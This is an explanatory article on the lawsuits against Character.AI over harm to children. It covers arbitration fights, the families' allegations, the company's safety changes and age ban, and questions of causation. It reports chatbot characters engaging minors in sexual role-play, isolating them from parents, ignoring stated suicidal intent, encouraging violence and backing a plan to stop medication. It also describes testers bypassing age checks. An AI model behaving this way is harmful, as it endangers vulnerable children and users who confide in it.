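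The families made largely the same legal claims as Garcia, but added one under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Only B.R. was young enough for the law to apply. The claim was weak because federal and state officials enforce the law, and courts have generally not let private families sue under it. The families also asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed the app's defects. The order would cover adults too, unless Character.AI could reliably tell which users were minors.

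### The arbitration dispute

On 10 March 2025, Character.AI asked the Texas court to send the case to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Arbitration is usually closed to the public, and the loser has very little right to appeal. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements.

The company's argument began with its sign-up screens. When J.F. created his account, new users had to tick a box accepting the terms of service. By the time B.R. signed up, they only had to press a button beside a notice that continuing meant acceptance. Both versions of the terms required individual arbitration for almost every dispute and waived the right to a jury trial or a class action.

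A.F. told the senators that the contract also capped Character.AI's liability at $100. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, an analysis of a later version of the terms, describes the same cap. The motion did not mention the cap, and sending the case to arbitration would not have made it valid. California law, which governed the terms, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful harm. But if the cap had held, even a family that proved its whole case could have recovered only $100 from Character.AI.

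A contract signed by a minor is valid, but the minor can usually cancel it before reaching adulthood or within a reasonable time afterwards. Lawyers call this disaffirming the contract. Both mothers did this on their children's behalf in the complaint, cancelling "any and all" agreements with the company.

Character.AI replied that the judge should not consider whether the cancellation had worked. The terms contained a delegation clause, which left all questions about the arbitration agreement, including whether it was enforceable, to the arbitrator. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Rent-A-Center v. Jackson (2010), a court must honour such a clause unless somebody challenges that clause specifically. The company argued that the families had not done so, because they had cancelled the entire contract. Under this reasoning, a child has to go to arbitration to establish that he was not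 required to arbitrate. Two federal appeals courts had accepted the reasoning in cases about Snap and the resale site StockX.

The company also argued that the children could not cancel the contract and keep its benefits. Somebody had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the suit began, and the families had said in their complaint that J.F. would return to the app at the first chance. The families had described this behaviour as a sign of addiction, but Character.AI used it as evidence that the children wanted to keep the contract, and said that addiction would make no legal difference.

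Google and the founders asked for arbitration on the same day, relying on Character.AI's terms, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). When the families sued, Google had emphasised that it was a separate company (Michigan Public, 2024), which fit awkwardly with its reliance on Character.AI's terms. But courts sometimes let a company rely on another's arbitration clause when the claims against the two are closely connected.

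The families had little to gain from persuading the judge to refuse arbitration, because Character.AI could appeal at once and, under another Supreme Court decision, Coinbase v. Bielski (2023), the case would have to stop during the appeal. The families replied later in March that the clause was "buried" in the terms and did not bind children. But they said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide, as quoted in MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

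Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the defendants' requests to arbitrate in April 2025. He issued a brief order and gave his reasons orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). His order is poor evidence that an app's terms can bind a child, because the families had already agreed to put the question to an arbitrator.

A.F. testified that Character.AI then refused to take part in the arbitration it had asked for. Later, she said, it made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his care team. She was a party to the dispute, and she did not explain in her testimony how the company could require a deposition after refusing to arbitrate.

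By 1 October, one of the two families had won a partial award, Mealey's reported in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the claims fell outside the arbitration provision. A magistrate judge then let that child's case resume in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Neither report names the child, though A.F.'s mention of a deposition suggests that it was J.F. The company had asked for arbitration and lost there against at least one family, but the process had kept that family out of court for about six months. The settlement came less than three months after the case resumed.

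Other judges have disagreed about whether a child who cancels a contract is still bound by its arbitration clause. In September 2025 the same federal district court in Texas refused to send a family to arbitration over an injury involving a camera drone. According to Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025), only the family's minor son had accepted the terms of the drone's app, and he had validly disaffirmed them.

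In Williams, a federal court in California sided with the company, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes. A minor's letter had disaffirmed "all contracts", and the court treated this as a challenge to the whole agreement, which the arbitrator had to decide. The court distinguished an earlier case in which the minor had disaffirmed "any" contract. The Texas families had written "any and all", so it is hard to say how that reasoning would have applied to them.

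### The Colorado and New York families

The three other families sued on 15 and 16 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Most of the details that follow come from an announcement by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), in which the families' lawyers summarised the allegations.

In the first Colorado case, Montoya v. Character Technologies, number 1:25-cv-02907, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued over the death of their 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, who lived in Thornton, near Denver. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes her as an honor roll student who loved art and felt isolated when she began confiding in a character called Hero. She started using the app in about August 2023, according to NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product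 After Teen Daughter’s Suicide* (2025), and died by suicide on 8 November, more than three months before Setzer.

Her parents allege that characters drew her into sexual conversations and isolated her from her family and friends. They also allege that she spoke of suicide only to the chatbots, telling them several times that she planned to take her life, and that the company neither intervened nor offered her help. If the chat logs match these allegations, her parents had a stronger argument about missing safeguards than Garcia did, because a simple keyword filter could have caught a plain statement of intent but not Setzer's indirect last messages.

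The lawyers also point out that Juliana and Setzer both wrote about "shifting" in their journals, and infer that she too believed she could enter the world of her characters. The shared word is weaker evidence than it looks, because "reality shifting" was already a fad among teenagers on TikTok by 2021. Its followers tried to move their minds into fictional worlds, often that of *Harry Potter*. Both children could have picked up the word there, although a character that answered as if it lived in such a world might have made the idea more convincing.

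In the second Colorado case, E.S. v. Character Technologies, the parents of T.S., a 13-year-old girl, sued in the same court, and their complaint arrived together with Montoya's. T.S. needed a smartphone for apps that managed a medical condition. Her parents blocked internet access, vetted every app she requested and used Family Link, Google's parental-control software. In August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI anyway, and they allege that obscene conversations had left her isolated and confused. The lawyers attribute her access to "backdoors" in devices and apps. The lawyers' summary does not mention self-harm, so her family's claim depended more on the sexual content than the others did.

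The New York case, P.J. v. Character Technologies, was in the federal court for the Northern District of New York, in Albany, and concerned a 15-year-old girl from Saratoga County whom the lawyers call Nina. She loved storytelling. The complaint alleges that characters from children's books such as the *Harry Potter* series engaged her in explicit role-play while her mother thought they were helping her with creative writing. IBTimes UK's *You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want* adds that one character told Nina that her mother was mistreating her. When parental controls were about to lock the app, Nina allegedly told a character that she wanted to die, and it did nothing to get her help.

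In December 2024 Nina's mother read about Setzer's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide. She survived, and her lawyers say she has stopped using Character.AI and is back to her old self. Her recovery supports the family's account. The defendants could have replied that she attempted suicide after losing the app, not after a conversation on it, and the family could have answered that her dependence on the app was part of the harm.

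The September suits also accused Google of misleading parents through the age rating in its Google Play store. That claim did not depend on who had built the language model or rented out the computers. CBS News reported that Google Play rated the app "Teen" when the families sued, while Apple rated it 17+. The difference would have helped the families, though Google could have replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings using developers' answers to a questionnaire.

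Law360's pages for *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* and *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* list no rulings between the filings and news of the settlement less than four months later.

### The harms alleged in the five cases

The five settled cases concerned six children. In the table, a dash means the family's main allegations do not include that harm. "Self-harm" excludes suicide and attempted suicide, and "violence" means violence towards other people.

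| Child | Case | Death | Attempted suicide | Self-harm | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Garcia (Florida) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| J.F., 17 | A.F. (Texas) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B.R., 11 | A.F. (Texas) | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Montoya (Colorado) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| T.S., 13 | E.S. (Colorado) | – | – | – | Yes | – |
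| "Nina", 15 | P.J. (New York) | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

Sexual content is the only harm alleged for all six children. Setzer, J.F., Juliana and Nina also allegedly withdrew from family or friends, and characters allegedly told J.F. and Nina that their parents were treating them badly. Only J.F.'s family describes self-harm or violence. The Colorado complaints mention "harm towards others", but in a general list of what the app has done to children, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025).

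The repetition is weaker evidence than six independent reports would be. The same firm chose the clients and helped write every complaint. Some of the language is identical, such as the phrase "a clear and present danger to American youth", which appears in both the Texas and Colorado complaints. A firm that already had a theory about sexual role-play would have known to ask new clients about it.

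A transcript attached to the Texas complaint also supports the allegation. In the middle of a sexual scene, the app displayed a notice that a reply had broken the company's guidelines. The character then resumed the scene, and the same thing happened several more times. The transcript labels the user only as "Child", and the user may have been one of the lawyers' testers. Even so, the transcript suggests that Character.AI's software could recognise and block such a reply but did not end the conversation.

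## Character.AI's safety changes and its ban on open-ended chat for minors

For a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI tried to make open-ended chat safer for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would instead ban users under 18 from open-ended chat.

### Filters, warnings and a model for teenagers

In October 2024, along with the crisis notices and reminders, Character.AI promised a separate language model for users under 18, according to Blockchain.News. It announced that model on 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued. The model had stricter filters and gave more cautious replies, according to The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*.

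Character.AI also stopped minors from editing a character's replies. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that users could do this to add material that the app might otherwise block. The change made teenagers' later chat logs more reliable as evidence than Setzer's, which included edited replies.

In March 2025 the company introduced a weekly email to parents that listed how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The email did not include their conversations, and the child had to sign up for it by entering a parent's address. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) notes that this option was not part of the app's sign-up process. An optional email would not have helped a parent like Juliana Peralta's mother, who told CBS News in *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* that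 she hadn't known the app existed.

Character.AI told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, what safeguards it had in place from July to September 2025. eSafety published the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* without testing them. Character.AI said it compared every user's messages with a list of terms about suicide and self-harm, and directed anyone who used one to sources of help. The list could miss indirect messages like Setzer's. The company said it also ran a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, on the model's replies to teenagers. It had no software to detect when a user's mood was getting worse, but was developing some.

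Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators. It had about 20 million monthly users, or about 1.25 million per moderator.

The company also gave teenagers fewer characters to choose from. In a 2025 test, Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 could not open some characters that an adult account could. But a child who had entered a false birth date still got the adult version, including its model and filters.

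### Tests of the teenage version

ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, two groups that campaign for children's safety online, ran the most detailed outside test before the ban. Their adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They chose ten popular characters to suit each child's interests and talked to every character for 15 minutes, giving the child's age in the first five minutes. They then had longer conversations with the 26 characters, out of 50, that had offered ideas and asked questions.

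In about 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful replies.

| Category | Harmful replies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a romance from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to be human or to feel abandoned |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Characters suggested robbery or a fake kidnapping |
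| Mental health risks | 58 | A character told a child to stop taking prescribed medication |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters sympathised with racist or misogynist ideas |

These results are strong evidence that the teenage version let harmful replies through. The accounts were registered to minors, and the researchers also stated the child's age in the chat, so the software had two signs that the user was a child.

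The results are much weaker evidence of what an ordinary teenager would have seen. The researchers spent most of their time with the liveliest characters and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They counted about one harmful reply every five minutes but did not count harmless ones, so the share of replies that were harmful is unknown. They also did not test adult accounts, so the teenage model may still have been an improvement on the adult one. Some readers would also dispute the categories. Goldman, for example, regards a character's claim to be human as part of the fiction.

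Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* similarly reported that its own testers easily got round Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers. In its assessment of the app, the organisation acknowledged some positive behaviour by the characters but advised against any use by people under 18.

### The announcement of October 2025

Pressure on Character.AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2025. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to supply information. The orders were for a general study of the industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In the same month, three more families sued and parents testified to the Senate. On 28 October two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

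Character.AI announced its own restriction the next day, saying it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system for estimating ages, according to Fortune (2025). The change would affect about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, called the change "a very bold step" in an interview quoted by *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

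The company said that journalists and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This was close to Garcia's argument, because a risk that remains when every filter works comes from the product's design rather than from a few bad replies that got through. But the company attributed these questions to others and did not say that it agreed or that the app had harmed anyone.

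Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. His colleague Meetali Jain, however, thought age limits should have been in place at launch. She also thought the ban gave the company no reason to design the product differently for adults, who could also be susceptible to manipulation. Kathleen Farley, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, compared the decision to the age ratings that film and video-game companies give their own products.

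### How the restriction worked

From 29 October, the app limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and the company planned to lower the limit to zero by 25 November. After that, minors could still read their old conversations but could not continue them or create characters.

Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the heaviest teenage users kept an hour of chat for several more weeks. The exception seems perverse because these users were most exposed to whatever risk the company wanted to remove, but suddenly losing the app could also be dangerous. Nina, the girl in the New York case, attempted suicide after her mother blocked it.

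To identify minors, Character.AI built a model that estimated users' ages from the characters they chose, their conversations and other data, such as linked social media accounts. Users classified as adults did not have to do anything. The company immediately moved those classified as under 18 to the restricted version, according to PiunikaWeb.

An adult who ended up there by mistake could submit a selfie, which software used to estimate their age. If the selfie was inconclusive, they could upload an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Character.AI said it never saw these documents, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025).

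This arrangement is much better at correcting the error of classifying an adult as a minor than the reverse. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors and that the model classifies 90% of each group correctly (both figures are invented). It would restrict 90 minors and miss ten, but it would also restrict 90 adults. Those adults could regain access with a selfie, while the ten minors would have no reason to report the mistake. The company could catch more minors by lowering the model's threshold for classifying someone as a minor, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

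Megan Garcia called the age verification plan "meaningless without transparency" about how the company would carry it out. Some age information was already available without a new model. A study of Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok (Georgetown Law, 2025) listed the age a user declares at sign-up and age data in network traffic among the things that can reveal a minor.

The company began removing open-ended chat in the United States on 24 November, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, and removed it in other countries later. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said at the time that nothing had changed for them. Australian teenagers lost open-ended chat in early 2026, after eSafety had questioned the company.

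Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with Stories, a form of interactive fiction. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). The company said Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats. The format leaves much less room for a child to confide in a character, or for months of conversation to become a romance. The plots can still be unsuitable for children, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories depicts explicit relationships and violence.

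### Evidence after the ban

In December 2025, CBS News journalists found it easy to lie about their age and reach open-ended chat. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked. They published no counts, and they tested getting into the app more than the age model, which might have flagged the account after more use. Even so, a child could have done the same and had many conversations before the model flagged the account.

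In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an investigation in which testers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots about violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. This result is harder to interpret because testers who gave a 13-year-old's birth date should not have been able to chat once the restriction had taken effect. They may have got round it by giving an adult's birth date, as CBS News had, or tested the app before the restriction reached one or both countries.

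The ban also left the characters largely unchanged for adults. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes conversations with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. Safeguards weakened as the conversations went on. Two characters came to support the tester's plan to stop taking antidepressants and drew up a schedule for it, and one encouraged the tester to follow its advice instead of a doctor's. Five conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the weakening is consistent with the way a long conversation influences the model's next reply.

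In October 2026, state attorneys general objected to the company's changes in a notice to the bankruptcy court, Bot Mutiny reported. They argued that the restriction protects only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not cover Stories. They also said it is voluntary, so Character.AI or a buyer could reverse it.

The first two objections apply to almost any age limit, including those on alcohol and cinema tickets, and an imperfect check can still keep many children out. How serious they are depends on how many minors the model misses, which a spot check cannot measure. The point about reversal is stronger because the company was losing money and a buyer might want its teenage users back. Kentucky was the only state that had sued over the app by then, and the others had failed to reach an agreement with the company before it filed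 for bankruptcy.

### Later repairs as evidence of fault

US courts generally don't let a jury treat the ban as an admission that the earlier app was unsafe. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. If a customer falls down a shop's cellar steps and the owner then installs a handrail, the customer cannot use the handrail as proof that the steps were dangerous. Otherwise the owner might leave the steps as they were until the case was over. The owner may also have learned of the danger from the accident, so the handrail doesn't show that he was careless beforehand.

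The rule would have covered all of these changes in the cases of Setzer and Juliana Peralta, who both died before October 2024. It would have helped the company less against the other families. Nina attempted suicide after the company had announced its crisis notices. If she told a character after the announcement that she wanted to die, and no notice appeared, her lawyers could have argued that the safeguard had failed. In August 2025, eight months after the company introduced its model for teenagers, T.S.'s parents discovered that she was using the app. For anything that happened to her in those months, the new model was part of the product she used, not a later repair.

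Under one exception to the rule, a plaintiff may use a later change to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If Character.AI had told a jury that it could not have kept minors out of open-ended chat, the families could have replied that it did so in November 2025. The company would have been wiser to concede the point, because it could always have closed open-ended chat to users who declared themselves under 18 without an age-estimation model, if it was willing to lose those users.

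Whether Character.AI should have acted earlier depends on what it knew when each child was using the app. CBS News read more than 300 pages of Juliana's conversations with the Hero character and found that she had mentioned feeling suicidal 55 times. If the app had included crisis notices then, one would probably have appeared at least once, although she could have closed it, as the journalists did. To prove negligence, her parents would have needed evidence that a careful company would have added such notices by the autumn of 2023.

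Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear but doesn't limit what the families could have requested in discovery. Many courts also admit evidence of the investigation that led to a repair, even when they exclude the repair itself. Character.AI's internal studies of its teenage users could therefore have been more useful to the families than the ban itself.

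## What the families would have had to prove about cause

Almost every claim that survived Conway's May 2025 ruling required proof that the defendants had caused harm, which she had assumed in that ruling. Discovery was due to run until May 2026, so a trial was very unlikely to begin before the second half of that year. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida closed the case after the parties reported their settlement on 7 January 2026, and no jury heard evidence about cause in any of the five cases.

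Lawyers usually divide causation into general causation, whether something can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation, whether it caused that harm in a particular person. If a man has a stroke a month after starting a new pill, his lawyers have to show that the pill can cause strokes and that it, rather than his thirty years of smoking, caused his. A jury in Orlando would have had to decide whether a companion chatbot can contribute to suicide or mental illness in a teenager, and whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. Both sides would have called psychiatrists and other experts. Conway would first have checked whether the experts' methods were sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony, and without expert evidence on general causation, Garcia could have lost before trial.

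She did not have to prove that the app was the only cause. Florida judges tell juries that carelessness is a legal cause of a death if it contributed substantially to the death and the death would not have happened without it, even if there were other causes. In California, where a couple sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's death, courts ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

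Garcia also had to connect the death to a particular fault, not just to the app, which would have been difficult for some of the faults she alleged. Setzer was 14 and Apple rated the app 12 and over, so even a perfect age check would have made no difference unless the company had also barred teenagers or given them a safer version. A crisis notice would probably have appeared when he wrote plainly about suicide, but nobody can say what he would have done after reading it. Conway's order noted that a plaintiff loses a failure-to-warn claim if she never read the label or already knew of the danger. The defendants objected that Garcia had not claimed to monitor her son's technology, use parental controls or read the warnings that come with software. Conway did not require her to say so in a complaint, but the defendants' lawyers would certainly have asked her about it in front of a jury.

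### Suicide as a break in the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. For example, a careless driver who crippled a man had to pay for the man's injuries, but not for his suicide a year later, even if pain from the injuries had led to it. The courts reasoned that people cannot ordinarily foresee that someone they have injured will die by suicide.

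The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, applied the rule as recently as 2024, in *Phelps v. Delphi Behavioral Health Group, LLC*. Two men in treatment for addiction were hurt when the treatment centre's van crashed. Their estates said that the injuries led to surgery, the surgery to painkillers, and the painkillers to a relapse. One man died of an overdose four months after the crash and the other after more than a year. The judges thought suicide was the closest comparison and held, under the general rule, that the centre was not liable for the deaths.

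Character.AI would surely have cited that decision, but the court did not publish it as binding precedent. The judges also refused to consider the estates' argument that the centre had "special knowledge" of its patients, because nobody had raised it in the lower court. Garcia could have raised it from the start. Her son and the character had also discussed suicide itself, whereas a van crash has no particular connection with an overdose.

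The rule has two exceptions. One covers a wrong that produces such "rage or frenzy" that the victim kills himself while in that state, which is a poor fit for ten months of role-play. The other covers hospitals and others with custody of the person, which Character.AI never had. Her best chance was to show that this suicide had been foreseeable. Florida's courts had allowed for that argument for decades. A 1973 Florida District Court of Appeal decision noted that both sides accepted that damages were possible if there was an "adequate causative relationship" between the wrong and a suicide attempt, but disagreed about what "adequate" meant.

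The most useful precedent for Garcia was the Eleventh Circuit's *Wyke v. Polk County School Board* (1997), about a 13-year-old boy in Florida who tried to kill himself twice at school within a few days. Staff knew something about both attempts, and one staff member read him Bible verses, but nobody told his mother. He died by suicide at home the day after the first known attempt, and a jury found the school board partly responsible. The board argued on appeal that it could not be liable for a suicide, but the judges answered that they could think of no facts that would have given the school more reason to expect one.

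They also discussed a contrasting case, in which a seaman jumped overboard after a death in his family. His employer was not liable because visible depression alone had not given it enough warning. Setzer's case falls between the two. He had told more than one character that he was thinking of suicide, but there is no public evidence that he had made an earlier attempt.

A year after *Wyke*, a Florida District Court of Appeal decided *Kirkman Road Sports Pub & Restaurant, Inc. v. Dempsey* (1998). A bar had served beer to a girl below the drinking age, and she died by suicide several hours later. The bar said it could not have foreseen this. The court held that the bar need not have foreseen the exact form of the injury, as long as a jury could find that some self-inflicted injury was a foreseeable result of her being drunk. In 2016 the Florida Supreme Court went further in a case about a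 doctor whose patient had phoned to say she was under strain and crying easily. The trial judge had ruled that the doctor had no duty to prevent her suicide. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, treating the foreseeability of her suicide as a question of fact for the jury, according to WGCU's *Supreme Court Rules Against Doctor in Sarasota Suicide* (2016). The Petrie-Flom Center's *Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment the Duty to Prevent Patient Suicide* (2016) adds that the ruling confined foreseeability to the question of cause, so a judge could no longer use it to find that the doctor owed no duty.

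None of these decisions makes a child's suicide automatically foreseeable. The minors' age helped the plaintiffs indirectly, because the school stood partly in the place of the boy's parents and a Florida statute already made bars liable for wilfully serving minors. Character.AI was neither a school nor a doctor, and no such statute covered chatbots. But Conway had accepted that Garcia's allegations, if true, would establish a duty of care. After the 2016 ruling, Garcia also had a good argument that a jury should decide whether the suicide was foreseeable.

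The jury would then have had to consider what it means for a chatbot company to know something, a question none of the older cases had raised. In *Wyke*, a mother had telephoned the school. Setzer typed his thoughts to a character, and probably no employee read them while he was alive. Character.AI could have said it had no idea he was in danger. Garcia could have answered that the company had built the software that received his messages and chosen not to have it raise an alarm. Although no court has said so, her answer seems better to me in principle, because a firm should not be able to avoid knowledge by automating its side of every conversation.

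Even if the families had won at trial, they might have recovered only part of their damages. In *Wyke*, the jury put the damages at $500,000 but assigned the school board 33% of the fault, so the board owed $165,000. The jury assigned 32% to the boy's mother and 35% to the woman he was living with, although neither had known he was suicidal. The appeals court asked Florida's Supreme Court whether the jury should have divided the fault in this way. Character.AI's lawyers could have argued that Setzer's parents were also partly at fault, though that might have offended the jury.

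### The likely evidence on each side

In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* (2026), law professor Miers argues that the users in the current chatbot suits had shown warning signs before they first used a chatbot. This describes Setzer less well than some of the others. His mother told the ABA Journal (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*) that he had loved sports, done well in school and enjoyed his family's company until 2023. The defence would have pointed to his childhood diagnosis of Asperger's, since autistic people have a higher than average risk of suicide. It could also have said that mental illness often first appears at about 14, regardless of which apps a child uses.

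The boy's therapist had blamed social media, according to Conway's summary of the complaint. That opinion could have helped Character.AI's defense, but the therapist had formed it without knowing about the app.

By the last five days of his life, Setzer had been in trouble at school and his parents had taken his phone, which would upset most teenagers. Garcia's answer to that was his journal, where he wrote that when he and the character were apart they both "get really depressed and go crazy". If he missed the character more than the phone itself, the confiscation supported her case.

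Both sides could have used the chat logs. Characters had discouraged Garcia's son from suicide several times, and in one conversation he told Daenerys that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. Even the most damaging reply, about not going through with it, began by telling him not to talk that way. The defence could have argued that the character was helping to keep him alive. Garcia's lawyers could have replied that a product that discourages suicide in most conversations is still defective if it fails to do so in one. That is a fair answer on whether the product was defective, but it doesn't settle whether the failure caused his death.

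The hard part for Garcia was showing that her son would have lived without the company's fault, and the sequence of events alone could not prove that. Techdirt's *Human Problems* calls such claims "a stretch" because so many overlapping factors shape a suicide, but the company's fault did not have to be the only cause.

The old rule about suicide would have mattered much less for J.F., B.R. and T.S., who survived and whose families did not allege a suicide attempt. The families would still have had to show that the app had made their children ill.

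### Research on teenagers and companion chatbots

Surveys show that chatbot use is common among young people. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Most named ChatGPT, which is not primarily a companion chatbot. In a British survey of 1,000 children, 64% of those aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. About 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition that required professional help.

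These figures seem inconsistent with Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, because the number who have used companions can hardly exceed the number who have used any chatbot. Some may have tried a companion once and stopped, or the two surveys may have used different definitions of "companion".

There is much less research on how chatbots affect their users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. People described comfort and practice for real relationships, but also dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. That finding would have helped Garcia explain how her son could call Dany an AI bot and still feel bound to her. But people who post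 about a chatbot are not typical users, and their posts cannot show how common these experiences are.

Questionnaires reach more people but still don't show whether chatbots caused the harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites one study of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, and another in which 283 people with mental health problems reported bad experiences such as social withdrawal and the reinforcement of false beliefs. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that among 1,004 Chinese university students, those more dependent on chatbots were also more depressed. A study of 200 students found only a slight link between dependence and anxiety and no statistically significant link with depression (*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*).

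All of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to chatbots. Both could be true, and there is some evidence for the second. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 adults and found that lonelier people aged 18 to 24 were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans.

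An experiment can separate them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a 28-day experiment in which researchers assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports mixed results from what appears to be the same trial. Heavy or emotional use was associated with more loneliness and reliance, while some people got short-term relief. But participants largely decided how much to use their assigned version, so the finding about heavy use has the same weakness as the questionnaires.

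Some users report benefits. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* cites a study in which 30 users of Replika, another companion app, said it had helped them avoid suicide. In a separate study of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. A defence expert would have mentioned both results, although people can find advice helpful without getting better.

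None of these studies compared suicides among users and non-users, and no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them. Tests in which adults pose as children in crisis, like those run on Character.AI, show what the software writes but not how it affects a child. On general causation, Garcia's experts could have explained plausibly how dependence and isolation might add to a teenager's risk, but they could not have cited a measured increase in suicides.

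### How many users would have died anyway

So many teenagers use chatbots that some users would die by suicide even if chatbots were harmless. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 1,952 suicides among people aged 14 to 18 in 2021, or 9 for every 100,000. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide and that the teenagers who died used them as often as other teenagers. If 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion, about 1,400 of the 1,952 would have tried one. If half use one regularly, about 1,000 would have been regular users.

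The number is smaller for Character.AI alone. The attorneys general counted 2.1 million US accounts of declared minors, and the CDC's rate implies about 21.7 million Americans aged 14 to 18. That is roughly one account for every ten teenagers, so about 190 deaths a year would be expected among users by coincidence. The figures come from different years, some accounts are surely dormant or duplicates, and some children lie about their age. But even half that number would leave far more bereaved families for a law firm to represent than the two in the settled cases. If lonely or troubled teenagers are more drawn to companions, the expected number is higher.

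The same arithmetic does not clear the company. If Character.AI raised its young users' risk of suicide by a fifth, it would cause about 38 extra deaths a year. Nobody would notice that increase in the national statistics, because a total of about 2,000 typically moves by 40 or 50 from one year to the next by chance alone.

An account on a dead child's phone is very weak evidence of cause, because about one teenager in ten might have one. A journal entry about joining a character in her world, or a last conversation in which the character urges the child to come, is stronger evidence because it would be far rarer if the chatbot had made no difference. Even that is not conclusive, since a boy who had already decided to kill himself might have said goodbye to a character he loved. Complete, dated logs could have narrowed the possibilities by showing who first brought up suicide, whether the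 child's mood sank during long sessions or was already low when he opened the app, and the original wording of the edited replies.

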